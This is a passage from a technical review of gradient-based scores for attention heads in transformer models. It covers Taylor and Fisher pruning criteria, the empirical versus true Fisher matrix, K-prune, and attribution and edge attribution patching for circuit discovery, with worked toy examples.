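Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, compared both orders on language models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They argue that the first-order term is not zero in their setting because the calibration text is not the training data. That is true, but they used just 10 samples of up to 128 tokens. Even at a perfect stationary point, an average over 10 independent samples would typically be off zero by about a third of σ, so part of any such score is sampling noise. Average accuracy before any retraining was:

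| Model and share of weights removed | Intact | Random | Sum first | Weight by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 20% | 63.25 | 52.69 | 53.25 | 56.69 |
| Vicuna-7B, 20% | 62.78 | 52.18 | 52.81 | 56.25 |
| ChatGLM-6B, 10% | 47.05 | 45.24 | 46.16 | 36.45 |

Summing before taking the absolute value barely beat random removal on the first two models. Scoring each weight separately did clearly better on those models but failed on ChatGLM, where it fell short of the 42.43 reached by pruning by weight size. Adding a second-order term changed the LLaMA result only from 56.69 to 56.82.

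These results don't show which score is better for heads. Ma and colleagues also removed MLP neurons, and their group score sums the scores of all the matrices in the group. For a head's whole slices, the derivation above implies that this sum counts the absolute gate gradient twice, once through W_V and once through W_O. It also adds two copies of the flattening effect, one from W_Q and one from W_K, although that effect is not part of removing the head.

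Later papers criticize gradient criteria on other grounds. *LLM-BIP* (2024) calls them unreliable because gradients are small in well-trained models, an objection that applies more to averaged gradients than to their spread. *MoreauPruner* (2024) reports that small perturbations of the weights can change which weights the plain gradient score selects. Most recently, *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) objects to the computation and memory that gradients require, and *TriSP* (2026) points out that LLM-Pruner stores a gradient for every pretrained weight. One remedy *TriSP* describes, LoRAPrune, estimates Taylor scores from small adapter matrices and can prune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Gate gradients also avoid most of the storage, since LLaMA-7B has 6.74 billion weights but only 1,024 heads. However, the backward pass still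 needs memory for the activations.

*Greedy-Gnorm* leaves the weights out of the score. It scores each head by the product of the gradient norms of its query, key and value matrices, and recomputes the scores after each removal. With about 20% of BERT's heads left, accuracy was 90.08%, down from 96.82%, and the method beat both random removal and a ranking by how spread out each head's attention is. Those comparisons don't show whether it would beat a Taylor score. Unlike the gate gradient, the Greedy-Gnorm score depends on how a head's scale is divided between its value and output matrices.

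## Fisher information of head masks

The mean squared gate gradient can substitute for the curvature of the average loss. *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used this substitution to prune language models in under three minutes without retraining. The substitution is safest when the model's confidence matches how often it is right, which is not always true for the models and data used in pruning.

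### From the loss to a score per head

Kwon and colleagues' method takes a model already fine-tuned for one task, about 2,000 examples from that task's training set, and a limit on arithmetic operations or running time. It puts a gate on every attention head and every MLP neuron. This gives BERT-base 12 × (12 + 3,072) = 37,008 gates, compared with 110 million weights, which stay fixed.

Write ξ for the vector of all gates and d = 1 − ξ, so that d has a 1 for each removed unit and a 0 for each remaining one. The second-order expansion of the average loss around the intact model is

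L(ξ) ≈ L(1) − gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

where g holds the average gate gradients and H is the Hessian with respect to the gates. Kwon and colleagues simplify this in three steps:

1. They drop gᵀd, assuming that training has reached a local minimum, where the average gate gradients are zero.
2. They replace H with the empirical Fisher matrix, F = (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ, where gₙ holds the gate gradients on example n. The entry for two units is the average product of their gate gradients.
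3. They keep only the diagonal of F. The predicted rise in loss is then the sum of ½Fᵢᵢ over the removed units, and Fᵢᵢ is E[gᵢ²].

Kwon and colleagues rule out forming the exact Hessian, which would have about 1.4 billion entries, although Hessian-vector products can supply exact curvature without constructing the full matrix. Their score comes from a second-order argument but needs only first derivatives. They note that earlier pruning papers had used the same score.

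### Choosing a mask within a budget

Heads and neurons share one budget. A head in BERT-base has as many weights as 128 MLP neurons, so the search has to determine how many of each to keep. It tries every number of remaining heads from 0 to 144. For each number, it keeps the highest-scoring heads, uses the rest of the budget for the highest-scoring neurons, and adds up the scores of everything removed. It then selects the mask with the lowest total.

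This simple search finds the best mask for the diagonal objective. Every head takes the same number of operations, so for any number of heads to remove, the best choice is the lowest-scoring ones. No score is negative, so removing more heads than the budget requires never helps.

Running time is harder to budget because it isn't proportional to the number of units. A layer with very few heads leaves most of the hardware idle and takes almost as long as one with a few more. Kwon and colleagues therefore measure layer times on the target hardware and approximate them as constant up to a threshold number of units and linear above it. The search keeps enough heads and neurons to reach the threshold in every layer, then distributes the remaining time as before.

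### Swapping heads within a layer

The diagonal treats each removal as independent of the others. Kwon and colleagues worry about two heads in a layer that do a similar job, where removing one does little harm and removing both does a lot. The off-diagonal entries of F carry some information about such pairs, because for any set of removed heads

dᵀFd = E[(sum of the removed heads' gate gradients)²]

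Masking two heads together therefore increases the loss by more than the sum of their separate increases if their gradients usually have the same sign, and by less if the signs are usually opposite.

The second stage uses the entries within each layer and ignores interactions across layers. It keeps the number of removals per layer from the first stage and changes only which units are removed. It considers each removed head once, starting with the highest-scoring, and swaps it for a remaining head if this lowers dᵀFd.

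Suppose a layer must lose two of its three heads. Heads A and B have identical gradients and score 0.04 each, while C scores 0.06 and its gradient is uncorrelated with theirs. The diagonal search removes A and B, for a total of 0.08. Including the off-diagonal entries raises the total for that pair to 0.04 + 0.04 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.16. The total for A and C is 0.10, so the method removes C instead of B.

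The off-diagonal entries can detect only limited redundancy, because none can exceed the geometric mean of the two corresponding diagonal entries. The predicted loss increase from removing two heads with equal scores is therefore at most four times that from removing one. In the two-head example with 1.8% exceptions, removing one head raises the average loss by 0.0728 and removing both raises it by 0.6031, more than eight times as much. If either head is enough by itself, which is the case that motivated the extra stage, both gate gradients and their average product are close to zero, so the matrix doesn't reveal the redundancy.

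### Tuning the gates that remain

In the last stage, the remaining gates can take any value. Kwon and colleagues tune them one layer at a time, from first to last, to bring the pruned model's activations after each layer as close as possible to the original model's. The layer's output is linear in its gates, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown per remaining unit, and it needs no labels or gradients. They add damping to stabilise the solution. If any gate falls outside the range from −10 to 10, they discard that layer's solution and stop tuning.

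If the two toy heads write identical vectors, closing one gate and setting the other to 2 restores the margin exactly. Removing a head would then have no effect after tuning, compared with an effect of 0.1088 without it. But a gate only scales its own head's output, so it can't replace a head that writes in a different direction.

### What each step adds

Kwon and colleagues pruned BERT-base to 60% of its operations on eight tasks and recorded the score after each stage:

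| | MNLI | SST-2 (sentiment) | SQuAD 1.1 | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 84.53 | 93.57 | 88.48 | 87.62 |
| Mask search | 81.21 | 92.13 | 82.66 | 84.47 |
| With rearrangement | 81.81 | 92.09 | 84.47 | 85.06 |
| With rearrangement and tuning | 82.51 | 92.49 | 86.72 | 86.33 |

The search alone loses 3.2 points on average. Swapping heads and neurons recovers 0.6 points, and tuning, which uses no importance score, recovers another 1.3.

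BERT-base could run without 30 to 40% of its operations while losing at most 1% accuracy. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, could run without up to 50% of its operations on two tasks within the same limit. The gain in speed was more modest, with BERT-base running on average 1.47 times as fast at a batch size of 256 and 1.34 times as fast at a batch size of 32.

The whole procedure took an average of 39 seconds on one GPU for sentence-level tasks and 135 seconds for SQuAD. Of the 39 seconds, computing gradients took about 9 and tuning about 26. Four methods that retrain the model took between 5 and 33 hours on MNLI. Using 4,000 or 8,000 calibration examples instead of 2,000 raised accuracy by up to 0.4 percentage points and took two to four times as long.

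Kwon and colleagues also tested weight size and a gradient-based score in the same pipeline, and the Fisher score clearly beat both, with or without rearrangement. Unlike Michel and colleagues, they compare scores across layers without dividing them by each layer's norm. This worked up to 8.6 points better than using the Fisher score to remove the same share of every layer. All of these experiments prune heads and neurons together, so they can't show how well the score ranks heads alone.

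### Three matrices

Replacing the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix is the least secure step. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, distinguish the Hessian from two matrices that papers often confuse with each other:

- The Fisher matrix (here the true Fisher) is the average of gₙgₙᵀ with labels drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities.
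- The empirical Fisher matrix is the same average with the labels in the dataset.

In the two-head example with every label correct, head 1 has these diagonal entries:

| Matrix | Calculation | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 4p(1 − p) | 0.0707 |
| True Fisher | 0.982 × 0.0360² + 0.018 × 1.9640² | 0.0707 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.0360² | 0.0013 |

Nearly all of the true Fisher entry comes from the 1.8% of draws that give the other answer, where the gradient is large. The dataset does not contain that answer, so the empirical Fisher leaves out this contribution. Half the empirical entry gives a predicted loss increase of 0.0006 from removing head 1, while the measured increase is 0.1088.

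The true Fisher equals the Hessian here because the margin is linear in the gates. In a transformer, the logits usually curve as a gate closes, which adds a term to the Hessian. That term is small when the predictions are close to the labels, so the true Fisher approaches the Hessian as the model fits the data better, as Kunstner and colleagues show. The empirical Fisher instead goes to zero, because the individual gradients do. In the toy example, the true entry is e^z times the empirical one, a factor of about 55 at a margin of 4 and about 3,000 at a margin of 8.

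The two kinds of Fisher matrix agree if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the answers and there is enough data. The version of the two-head example with 1.8% exceptions meets these conditions, and all three entries are 0.0707. Kunstner and colleagues consider the conditions unlikely to hold in practice, especially for large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already warned that the empirical version is considerably less useful as a curvature matrix.

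A constant error factor would not change a ranking, but this factor depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the model's preferred answer is always right. Head A adds 2 to the margin on half the examples, where the total margin is 4, and head B adds 0.2 on the other half, where the total margin is 1.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rise in average loss | 0.0544 | 0.0289 |
| True Fisher | 0.0353 | 0.0039 |
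| Empirical Fisher | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Average absolute gate gradient | 0.0180 | 0.0269 |

The true Fisher ranks A first, which matches the measurement. The empirical Fisher incorrectly ranks B first because it gives little weight to examples that the model answers confidently and correctly. The average absolute gate gradient also incorrectly ranks B first.

The true Fisher need not take more computation than the empirical Fisher. Drawing one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate with a single backward pass, as Kunstner and colleagues point out. But the estimate can be noisy. For a head like those in the two-head example, 2,000 examples would yield only about 36 draws of the rare answer, and the standard error would be about 16% of the score. If there are only a few possible labels, one can compute the average over them exactly instead.

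Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, compared the two versions for choosing which 0.5% of BERT-large's weights to fine-tune. Both gave an average score of 82.5. This is weak evidence about pruning, because they computed the Fisher scores before fine-tuning, with a randomly initialised output layer. When a model gives two answers equal probability, the squared gradient is the same for either label, so the choice of label makes no difference. Pruning a fine-tuned model that is confident and usually right is a much harder test for the empirical version.

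### Average size or average square

As with the Taylor criteria, squaring can reverse the order of two heads:

| Gate gradient | Average absolute value | Average square |
|---|---|---|
| Head A: +0.1 or −0.1 on every example | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Head B: 0.8 on one example in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.08 | 0.064 |

Michel and colleagues' score would remove B first, and the Fisher score would remove A first. If the squares approximate the curvature, removing A should raise the average loss by 0.005 and removing B by 0.032, so the Fisher order is better for keeping the average loss low. If they don't, the derivation gives no reason to prefer the Fisher order.

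The square also needs more calibration data. A sample of ten examples would miss B's gradient completely 35% of the time, and B would look useless. With 2,000 examples, the standard error of B's score is about 7%, but a head that matters on only one example in a thousand would still be missed about 14% of the time.

### When the calibration data differ from the training data

Kwon and colleagues calibrated on the task's own training set, where their convergence assumption is most plausible. Other data can bring back the first-order term, as Ma and colleagues argued for LLM-Pruner. Kunstner and colleagues' analysis of the empirical Fisher shows what happens to the score in that case:

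E[g²] = variance of g + (average of g)²

The empirical entry includes the square of the first-order term that the derivation dropped, which loses the term's sign. In the two-head example with every label correct, the variance is zero, so the entire empirical entry of 0.0013 is the square of the average gradient.

Suppose the toy model learned from data where its preferred answer was right 98.2% of the time, and someone calibrates it on data where the share is different:

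| Share of calibration examples where the preferred answer is right | Average gate gradient of head 1 | Rise in loss predicted by the empirical Fisher | Measured change in loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.0360 | 0.0006 | +0.1088 |
| 98.2% | 0 | 0.0353 | +0.0728 |
| 90% | +0.1640 | 0.1935 | −0.0912 |

On the harder data the model is overconfident, and removing a head helps by reducing that overconfidence. But the Fisher score makes the head look more than five times as important as it did on the original data. Using the exact Hessian wouldn't fix this, because it predicts a rise of 0.0353 in all three cases. The full expansion, which includes the first-order term, gives −0.1287 for the last row, which at least has the right sign.

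Checking the assumption takes little extra computation, since the gradients are already available. The check is the ratio of the square of a head's average gate gradient to the average of its squared gate gradients. At a stationary point, sampling noise alone makes this ratio about 1/N, or 0.0005 for 2,000 examples. In the last row of the table the ratio is 0.07, about 140 times the value expected from noise.

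### K-prune

Park, Choi and Kang (2023), in *Accurate Retraining-Free Pruning for Pretrained Encoder-Based Language Models*, kept the squared gate gradient but pruned the attention and MLP layers one at a time, from bottom to top, instead of choosing all the removals at once. At each layer, their method, K-prune, scores the units in that layer and all later ones, removes low-scoring units from that layer only, adjusts the remaining weights, and then computes new scores. The adjustment solves for whole output matrices, whereas Kwon and colleagues tune a single number per head.

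K-prune also replaces the loss with the KL divergence between the original and pruned models' predictions, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and needs no labels. The divergence is at its minimum when every gate is 1, so its first-order term is exactly zero on any calibration data. But the published score squares the gradient of this divergence, and that gradient is also zero on every example until the model changes. Taken literally, the formula gives every unit a score of zero at the first layer, even though the divergence curves there (its second derivative is 0.0707 in the two-head example). Park and colleagues can add a second measure, the squared size of the unit's output, but one of their two standard settings gives it no weight.

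They tested what each part contributes by removing 80% of BERT's operations:

| | MRPC (paraphrases) | SQuAD 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| K-prune | 84.80 | 74.16 |
| Size of the loss gradient as the score | 84.07 | 72.55 |
| Same share removed from every layer | 81.71 | 67.10 |
| No gradual pruning or weight adjustment | 68.38 | 16.50 |

Going back to a plain gradient score lowers performance by at most 1.6 points, while leaving out the gradual repair lowers it by 58 points on SQuAD. Park and colleagues report gains of up to 58 points over Kwon and colleagues' method and another method without retraining, and most of that advantage probably comes from the repair too. When the loss was kept below 3 points, K-prune made BERT 2.65 times as fast on average over four tasks, compared with 1.87 times for Kwon and colleagues' method.

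Park and colleagues also pruned two decoder models. They calibrated on 128 sentences of web text and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Removing 20% raised perplexity from 14.67 to 15.74 for OPT-1.3B, and from 12.46 to 12.51 for OPT-2.7B. This shows that K-prune can tolerate some difference between calibration and test data, though they didn't compare these results with calibration on Wikipedia text. The experiment doesn't test Kwon and colleagues' convergence assumption, which K-prune doesn't need.

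### Heads that share keys and values

Many recent decoder models use grouped-query attention, where several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. When pruning such models, *EfficientLLM* (2025) removes a shared key and value only when all of their query heads have been removed. Under this rule, the last query head removed from a group frees more computation than the others, so Kwon and colleagues' proof that their search is optimal no longer applies to single query heads. It still applies if the search removes whole groups of equal size.

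A group of heads needs one shared gate, whose gradient is the sum of the heads' gate gradients. The group's Fisher score is therefore the average square of that sum, which can differ greatly from the sum of the heads' scores. If four heads each have a gradient of 0.1 on every example, their separate scores add up to 0.04, but the group's score is 0.16. If two of the gradients are −0.1 instead, the group's score is zero.

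Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, adapted Kwon and colleagues' score to Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, making one decision per group. They wanted to choose heads that could attend to only the latest 1,024 tokens, which saves memory on long texts. Such a head still produces an output, so the experiment tests the score as a ranking for a milder change than removal. With half of the attention restricted in this way, the models scored as follows at finding a fact hidden in a long text:

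| | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Best of five other fixed rankings | 64.8 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 81.2 |
| Fisher ranking | 76.4 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 81.5 |
| Direct search (BOSCH) | 78.3 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 86.3 |

The Fisher ranking beat the other fixed rankings on every model here, but it didn't lead in every test. On LongBench, a set of question-answering tasks with long texts, it scored 39.6 on the 14B model, against 45.6 for the best fixed ranking. With seven eighths of the attention restricted, another fixed ranking was better at finding hidden facts on all four models. Ghaddar and colleagues argue that fixed rankings fail because a head's behaviour can change once other heads have changed. In their direct search, many heads selected at a ratio of one half were no longer selected at higher ratios.

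Grouping also makes exact measurement more practical, since a model with 36 layers and 8 groups per layer has only 288 groups to test. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) scores each group by the model's perplexity without it. Repeating the measurements after each removal would still take too much computation, so the method removes as many groups per round as one attention layer originally had.

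## Attribution patching

Pruning studies measure what a model loses when a head is removed. Interpretability researchers usually have a narrower question, such as which heads carry the information that makes a model answer "Mary" instead of "John". They can test this with activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from a contrast prompt and requires one run per head. Nanda developed a gradient version at Anthropic in early 2022 and named it attribution patching.

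### The method

Nanda's test case is indirect object identification, a task on which researchers had already mapped the relevant heads of GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The contrast prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. In its most common form, the method has four steps:

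1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output h.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and save every head's output h′.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt and save the gradient g at every head's output.
4. Score each head by (h′ − h) · g.

Attribution patching therefore scores all the heads with two forward passes and one backward pass. Both methods must be rerun for each new pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues built 120 prompt pairs for this task from six names. Patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on all of these pairs would take 17,280 forward passes. Attribution patching would take 240 forward and 120 backward passes, about as much computation as 480 forward passes.

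A head with a two-number output shows the arithmetic. Suppose the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and at the last position

h = (3, 1),  h′ = (−1, 2),  g = (0.5, −1)

The change is h′ − h = (−4, 1), so the score is −4 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −3. Patching this head should lower the logit difference by 3, with 2 from the first entry and 1 from the second. If the logit difference on the clean prompt is 4, it should fall to 1 after patching, so "Mary" should still have the higher logit.

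### Which prompt and which metric

Nanda originally took the gradient on the contrast prompt and scored each component by (h − h′) · g, which estimates the effect of patching a clean activation into the contrast run. He notes that the method works the same way in the other direction. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt, as in the steps above. The two versions estimate different interventions, and their errors can differ in size.

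Suppose the example head is in the last layer and everything after it is linear, so g is the same on both prompts. Let the logit difference be 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the contrast prompt, and let "Mary" and "John" be the only possible answers. The loss is the negative log probability of "Mary".

| Metric | Patch | Measured change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Contrast output into clean run | −3 | −3 |
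| Logit difference | Clean output into contrast run | +3 | +3 |
| Loss | Contrast output into clean run | +0.295 | +0.054 |
| Loss | Clean output into contrast run | −2.705 | −2.946 |

With the loss as the metric, the estimate from the gradient on the clean prompt misses more than four fifths of the effect, because the model is already nearly certain there. The estimate from the gradient on the contrast prompt is only 9% too large, but this doesn't show that the contrast prompt is better in general. In tests on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that a corrected version of the estimate ranked components notably worse when they patched clean activations into the contrast run, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

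They used the log probability of the clean answer in their main experiments. They note that the logit difference might favour the linear estimate, but they have reservations about it because it depends on which wrong answer one picks, and a prompt may have several plausible continuations. They briefly compared three metrics on Pythia-12B, and the choice did not seem to matter much for how well the estimates ranked components.

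A different problem affects both metrics when the model is confident on both prompts. Patching a clean activation into the contrast run can improve the score merely by weakening the wrong answer. In the example, setting all the logits to zero would move the logit difference from −4 to 0, halfway to its clean value, without adding any information about Mary. Nanda suspects that this happens with facts about landmarks. A patch at one token may bring in information about the Eiffel Tower, while a patch at another may only stop the model from recognizing the Colosseum, and both raise "Paris" relative to "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2024) observed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that researchers had little consensus on such choices even for exact patching.

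Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that one popular metric, the KL divergence from the clean run's predictions, makes every score zero on the clean prompt because its gradient there is zero, as in K-prune's first layer. Taking the gradient on the contrast prompt avoids this problem because the predictions there differ from the clean ones.

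The metric can also come from inside the model rather than from its final output. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts attribution patching to look for heads that drive individual internal features of a model that processes images and text. One high-scoring head attended to the relevant part of the image across several questions about what was "on top of" something, while the lowest-scoring heads did not. This makes the ranking plausible, but where a head attends doesn't measure its effect.

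### Whole heads or their parts

The saved activations and gradients can also be used to score parts of a head. Kramár and colleagues score each head's query, key, value and output separately at each token position. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a 15-token prompt gives 144 × 4 × 15 = 8,640 parts. Patching each part separately on 120 prompt pairs would take about a million runs, while attribution patching needs no more passes than it does for whole heads.

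A large query or key score suggests that a head matters because of where it attends, and a large value score suggests that it matters because of what it copies. The output score is still useful because the query score is zero when the query is the same on both prompts, however important the head is.

The scores of a head's parts don't add up to the score of the head. Suppose a head attends to one informative token and gives the rest of its attention to a token with a value of zero. On the clean prompt, the informative token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 2. On the contrast prompt, it has an attention weight of 0.1 and a value of −1. The gradient at the head's output is 1.

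| What changes | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Value only | 0.9 × (−1 − 2) | −2.7 |
| Attention weight only | (0.1 − 0.9) × 2 | −1.6 |
| Whole output | 0.1 × (−1) − 0.9 × 2 | −1.9 |

Each estimate is correct for its own intervention if the metric is linear in the head's output. But the first two estimates sum to −4.3, more than twice the effect of changing the whole output, because the new value hardly matters once the head stops attending to it. Scores for queries and keys also depend on a linear approximation to the softmax, which is often inaccurate and has a separate correction.

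Scores for heads in different layers can't simply be added either, because part of the earlier head's estimated effect may pass through the later head and be counted twice.

### The gate gradient under another name

The gate that Michel and colleagues used multiplies a head's output by ξ. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalised it so that closing the gate brings in the head's output on the contrast prompt:

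gated output = ξh + (1 − ξ)h′

The gated output changes at the rate h − h′ as the gate opens, so by the chain rule

∂M/∂ξ = (h − h′) · g, taken at ξ = 1

Closing the gate changes ξ by −1, which gives a first-order estimate of (h′ − h) · g, the attribution patching score. Setting h′ to zero leaves −h · g, the gate gradient estimate for removing the head. The two estimates therefore use the same formula and the same gradient, and differ only in the replacement value. In the first example, the gate gradient is h · g = 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.5, so removing the head should lower the logit difference by 0.5, whereas patching the head should lower it by 3.

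| | In pruning | In interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Usual name | Gate gradient, Taylor score | Attribution patching |
| Replacement value | Zero | Output on a contrast prompt |
| Usual metric | Training loss | Logit difference or log probability |
| Heads of interest | Lowest-scoring, to delete | Highest-scoring, to study |

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the pruning papers used similar formulas earlier. They also average the absolute scores over prompt pairs, much as Michel and colleagues average absolute gate gradients over examples.

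In pruning, the average gate gradient is zero at a stationary point of training because it is a sum of weights times their gradients. The extra term h′ · g in attribution patching is not such a sum, because it combines an output from one prompt with a gradient from another. Its average therefore need not be zero, even if the metric is the training loss.

Some interpretability work also uses the zero version. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scores neurons by their activation times a modified gradient, with no contrast prompt. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses the contrast version of the gate and trains the gates to find a small set of components that still produces the right answer. At the start of such training, when every gate is 1, the gradient of the task metric with respect to each gate is the negative of the attribution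 patching score.

### Scoring connections

To study how heads work together, which a list of important heads doesn't show, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from one node to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Patching an edge changes what the later node receives from the earlier one, while every other node still receives the earlier node's clean output.

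GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The later head in each pair reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, which makes 28,512 edges between heads alone. Exact patching would take one forward pass for each. Nanda described a first-order version, and Syed and colleagues turned it into a procedure for finding circuits, the small subgraphs that carry out a particular task. They called it edge attribution patching. For an edge from node u to node v,

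score(u → v) = (contrast output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient at v's input)

The gradient here includes only effects that pass through v. One backward pass is still enough, because all the edges into v share one gradient, as the heads in a layer do.

Suppose three earlier nodes change by (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1) between the prompts, and the gradient at the query input of v is (0.5, −0.2). The dot products of these changes with the gradient give edge scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.7. They sum to −0.6, which equals the score for the total change in the input, (0, 3). Any input's score can be divided among its sources in this way.

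The number of passes stays the same, but the number of dot products grows with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár and colleagues calculate that on Pythia-2.8B, the dot products already take more computation than obtaining their input vectors.

To get a circuit, Syed and colleagues average the absolute score of each edge over prompt pairs and keep the k edges with the highest averages. They compared this method with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out largely by hand. ACDC, developed by Conmy and colleagues, works through the graph and removes edges that make little difference when patched. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits best on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. On the name task, only six edges outside the known circuit had absolute scores above 0.25.

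Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are an imperfect standard, and the method is worse at predicting measured effects than at recovering the circuits. It is also surprising that an approximation to patching beat ACDC, which patches exactly. When Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with their generalised gate gradient, ACDC did better. The formula is the same, so scoring edges instead of whole components may explain part of the reversal, though other differences between the two experiments could matter too.

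Taking the absolute value of the scores discards information. On the name task, edges from the heads that copy the right name to the output mostly scored below zero, because patching them lowers the logit difference. Edges from heads that lower the right name's logit mostly scored above zero. Edges from the heads that detect the repeated name had scores centred around zero, even though these heads belong to the circuit.

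Researchers still use this approach, often with a different gradient. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant that averages gradients along a path between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to score all components at once in a large comparison of circuits.

### Screening and verification

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking them by other means. The simplest check, which Kramár and colleagues call verification, is to rank the components by the absolute value of their estimates and run activation patching on the top ones. GPT-2 XL has 120,000 combinations of head and position on a 100-token prompt. Screening them takes about four runs and verifying the top 1,000 takes another 1,000, for a total of less than 1% of the runs needed to patch every combination.

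Verification catches only one kind of mistake. Suppose three heads have these scores, and there is time to verify two:

| Head | Estimate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.6 |

Patching A and B confirms A and shows that B is a false positive, which wastes one run. C is a false negative that goes unnoticed because nobody patches it. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge estimates by how many runs it takes, working down the list, to find all the most important components. A component with a large effect but a tiny estimate makes this number very high.

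The same weakness affects a combination that Syed and colleagues recommend, in which edge attribution patching removes most of the edges and ACDC then tests those that remain. ACDC can't restore an edge that the first step has removed. The combination still gave better results than edge attribution patching alone on a task about completing Python documentation.

Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound the size of any missed effect. They patch random subsets of components, including each component with a small probability, such as 1%. For every component outside the top of the ranking, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates that component's effect, and a statistical test gives an upper bound on the effect at a chosen confidence level. Each run tests many components together, so over a large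 set of prompt pairs this takes far less computation than verifying the top 1,024 components on every pair.

The bound assumes that the effects of patched components are roughly additive. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for one component is off by its total interaction with all the others, multiplied by the chance of inclusion. A 1% chance keeps this error small unless the interactions are large or numerous, but each component then appears in only about one run in a hundred, so a tight bound takes many runs.

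## The replacement value each score assumes

Every first-order score for a head's output can be written with an explicit replacement value r:

estimate = (r − h) · g

h is the head's current output, and g is the gradient of the metric at that output. The choice of replacement value r determines which intervention the score estimates and affects how accurate the estimate is likely to be.

### One gradient, several scores

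Michel and colleagues' score sets the replacement value r to zero, while attribution patching sets it to the head's output on a contrast prompt. Summing weight times gradient over a head's output matrix gives the gate gradient, so this score also assumes r is zero. A centred score sets r to μ, the head's average output over a dataset.

A method's name doesn't always indicate its replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of heads that compensate for the loss of others, includes attribution patching as a baseline but computes it as gradient times activation, so the replacement value is zero and there is no contrast prompt.

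Suppose head 1 in the two-head example contributes 2 to the margin on the current prompt and 1.5 on average. On a contrast prompt with the two answers exchanged, it contributes −2. The loss changes by −0.0180 per unit of margin, so the scores are:

| Replacement | Change in margin | Estimated rise in loss | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.5 | 0.0090 | 0.0116 |
| Zero | −2 | 0.0360 | 0.1088 |
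| Contrast prompt | −4 | 0.0719 | 0.6750 |

All three estimates use the same stored gradient, g. Changing the replacement from r to r′ adds (r′ − r) · g to the estimate, so a researcher who has also saved the head's average output can convert one score into another without rerunning the model. In this example, changing the replacement from the average to zero adds 1.5 × 0.0180 = 0.0270.

### Heads that act as a constant bias

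If head 1 contributes 2 on every prompt, its average is also 2 and the average-based estimate is zero. That estimate is exact, because replacing a constant with itself changes nothing. The zero-based estimate is still 0.0360, and removing the head still raises the loss by 0.1088. The rest of the model depends on the fixed vector the head supplies, but that vector carries no information about the prompt. An engineer could delete the head and add the vector to the layer's bias without changing the model's output.

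Some of this constant part can come from the value bias. If a model's values have a bias b, it adds the same vector W_O b to the head's output at every position of every prompt, because the attention weights sum to 1. Moving this vector into the layer's output bias leaves the model's predictions unchanged but changes the gate gradient. If half of head 1's contribution came from the value bias, the move would halve the zero-based estimate to 0.0180. The average-based estimate would stay the same because h and μ shift by the same amount. Two programs that store the same model's biases differently can therefore give different gate gradients.

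Whether a head counts as constant also depends on the dataset. A head that responds to English text in general may have nearly the same output on every prompt of an English name task, but not on a multilingual dataset. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, average each head's output at each token position. Because prompts differ in length, the last position may occur in only one prompt, and the average there would be that prompt's own output. They therefore pool the later positions.

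Centring doesn't remove the need for absolute values either. At a stationary point of training, h · g averages to zero, as the derivation from the weights showed. If the layer has a trainable output bias, the gradient summed over positions also averages to zero. If μ is also the same at every position, then μ · g averages to zero, and so does the centred score.

### Longer steps and unfamiliar outputs

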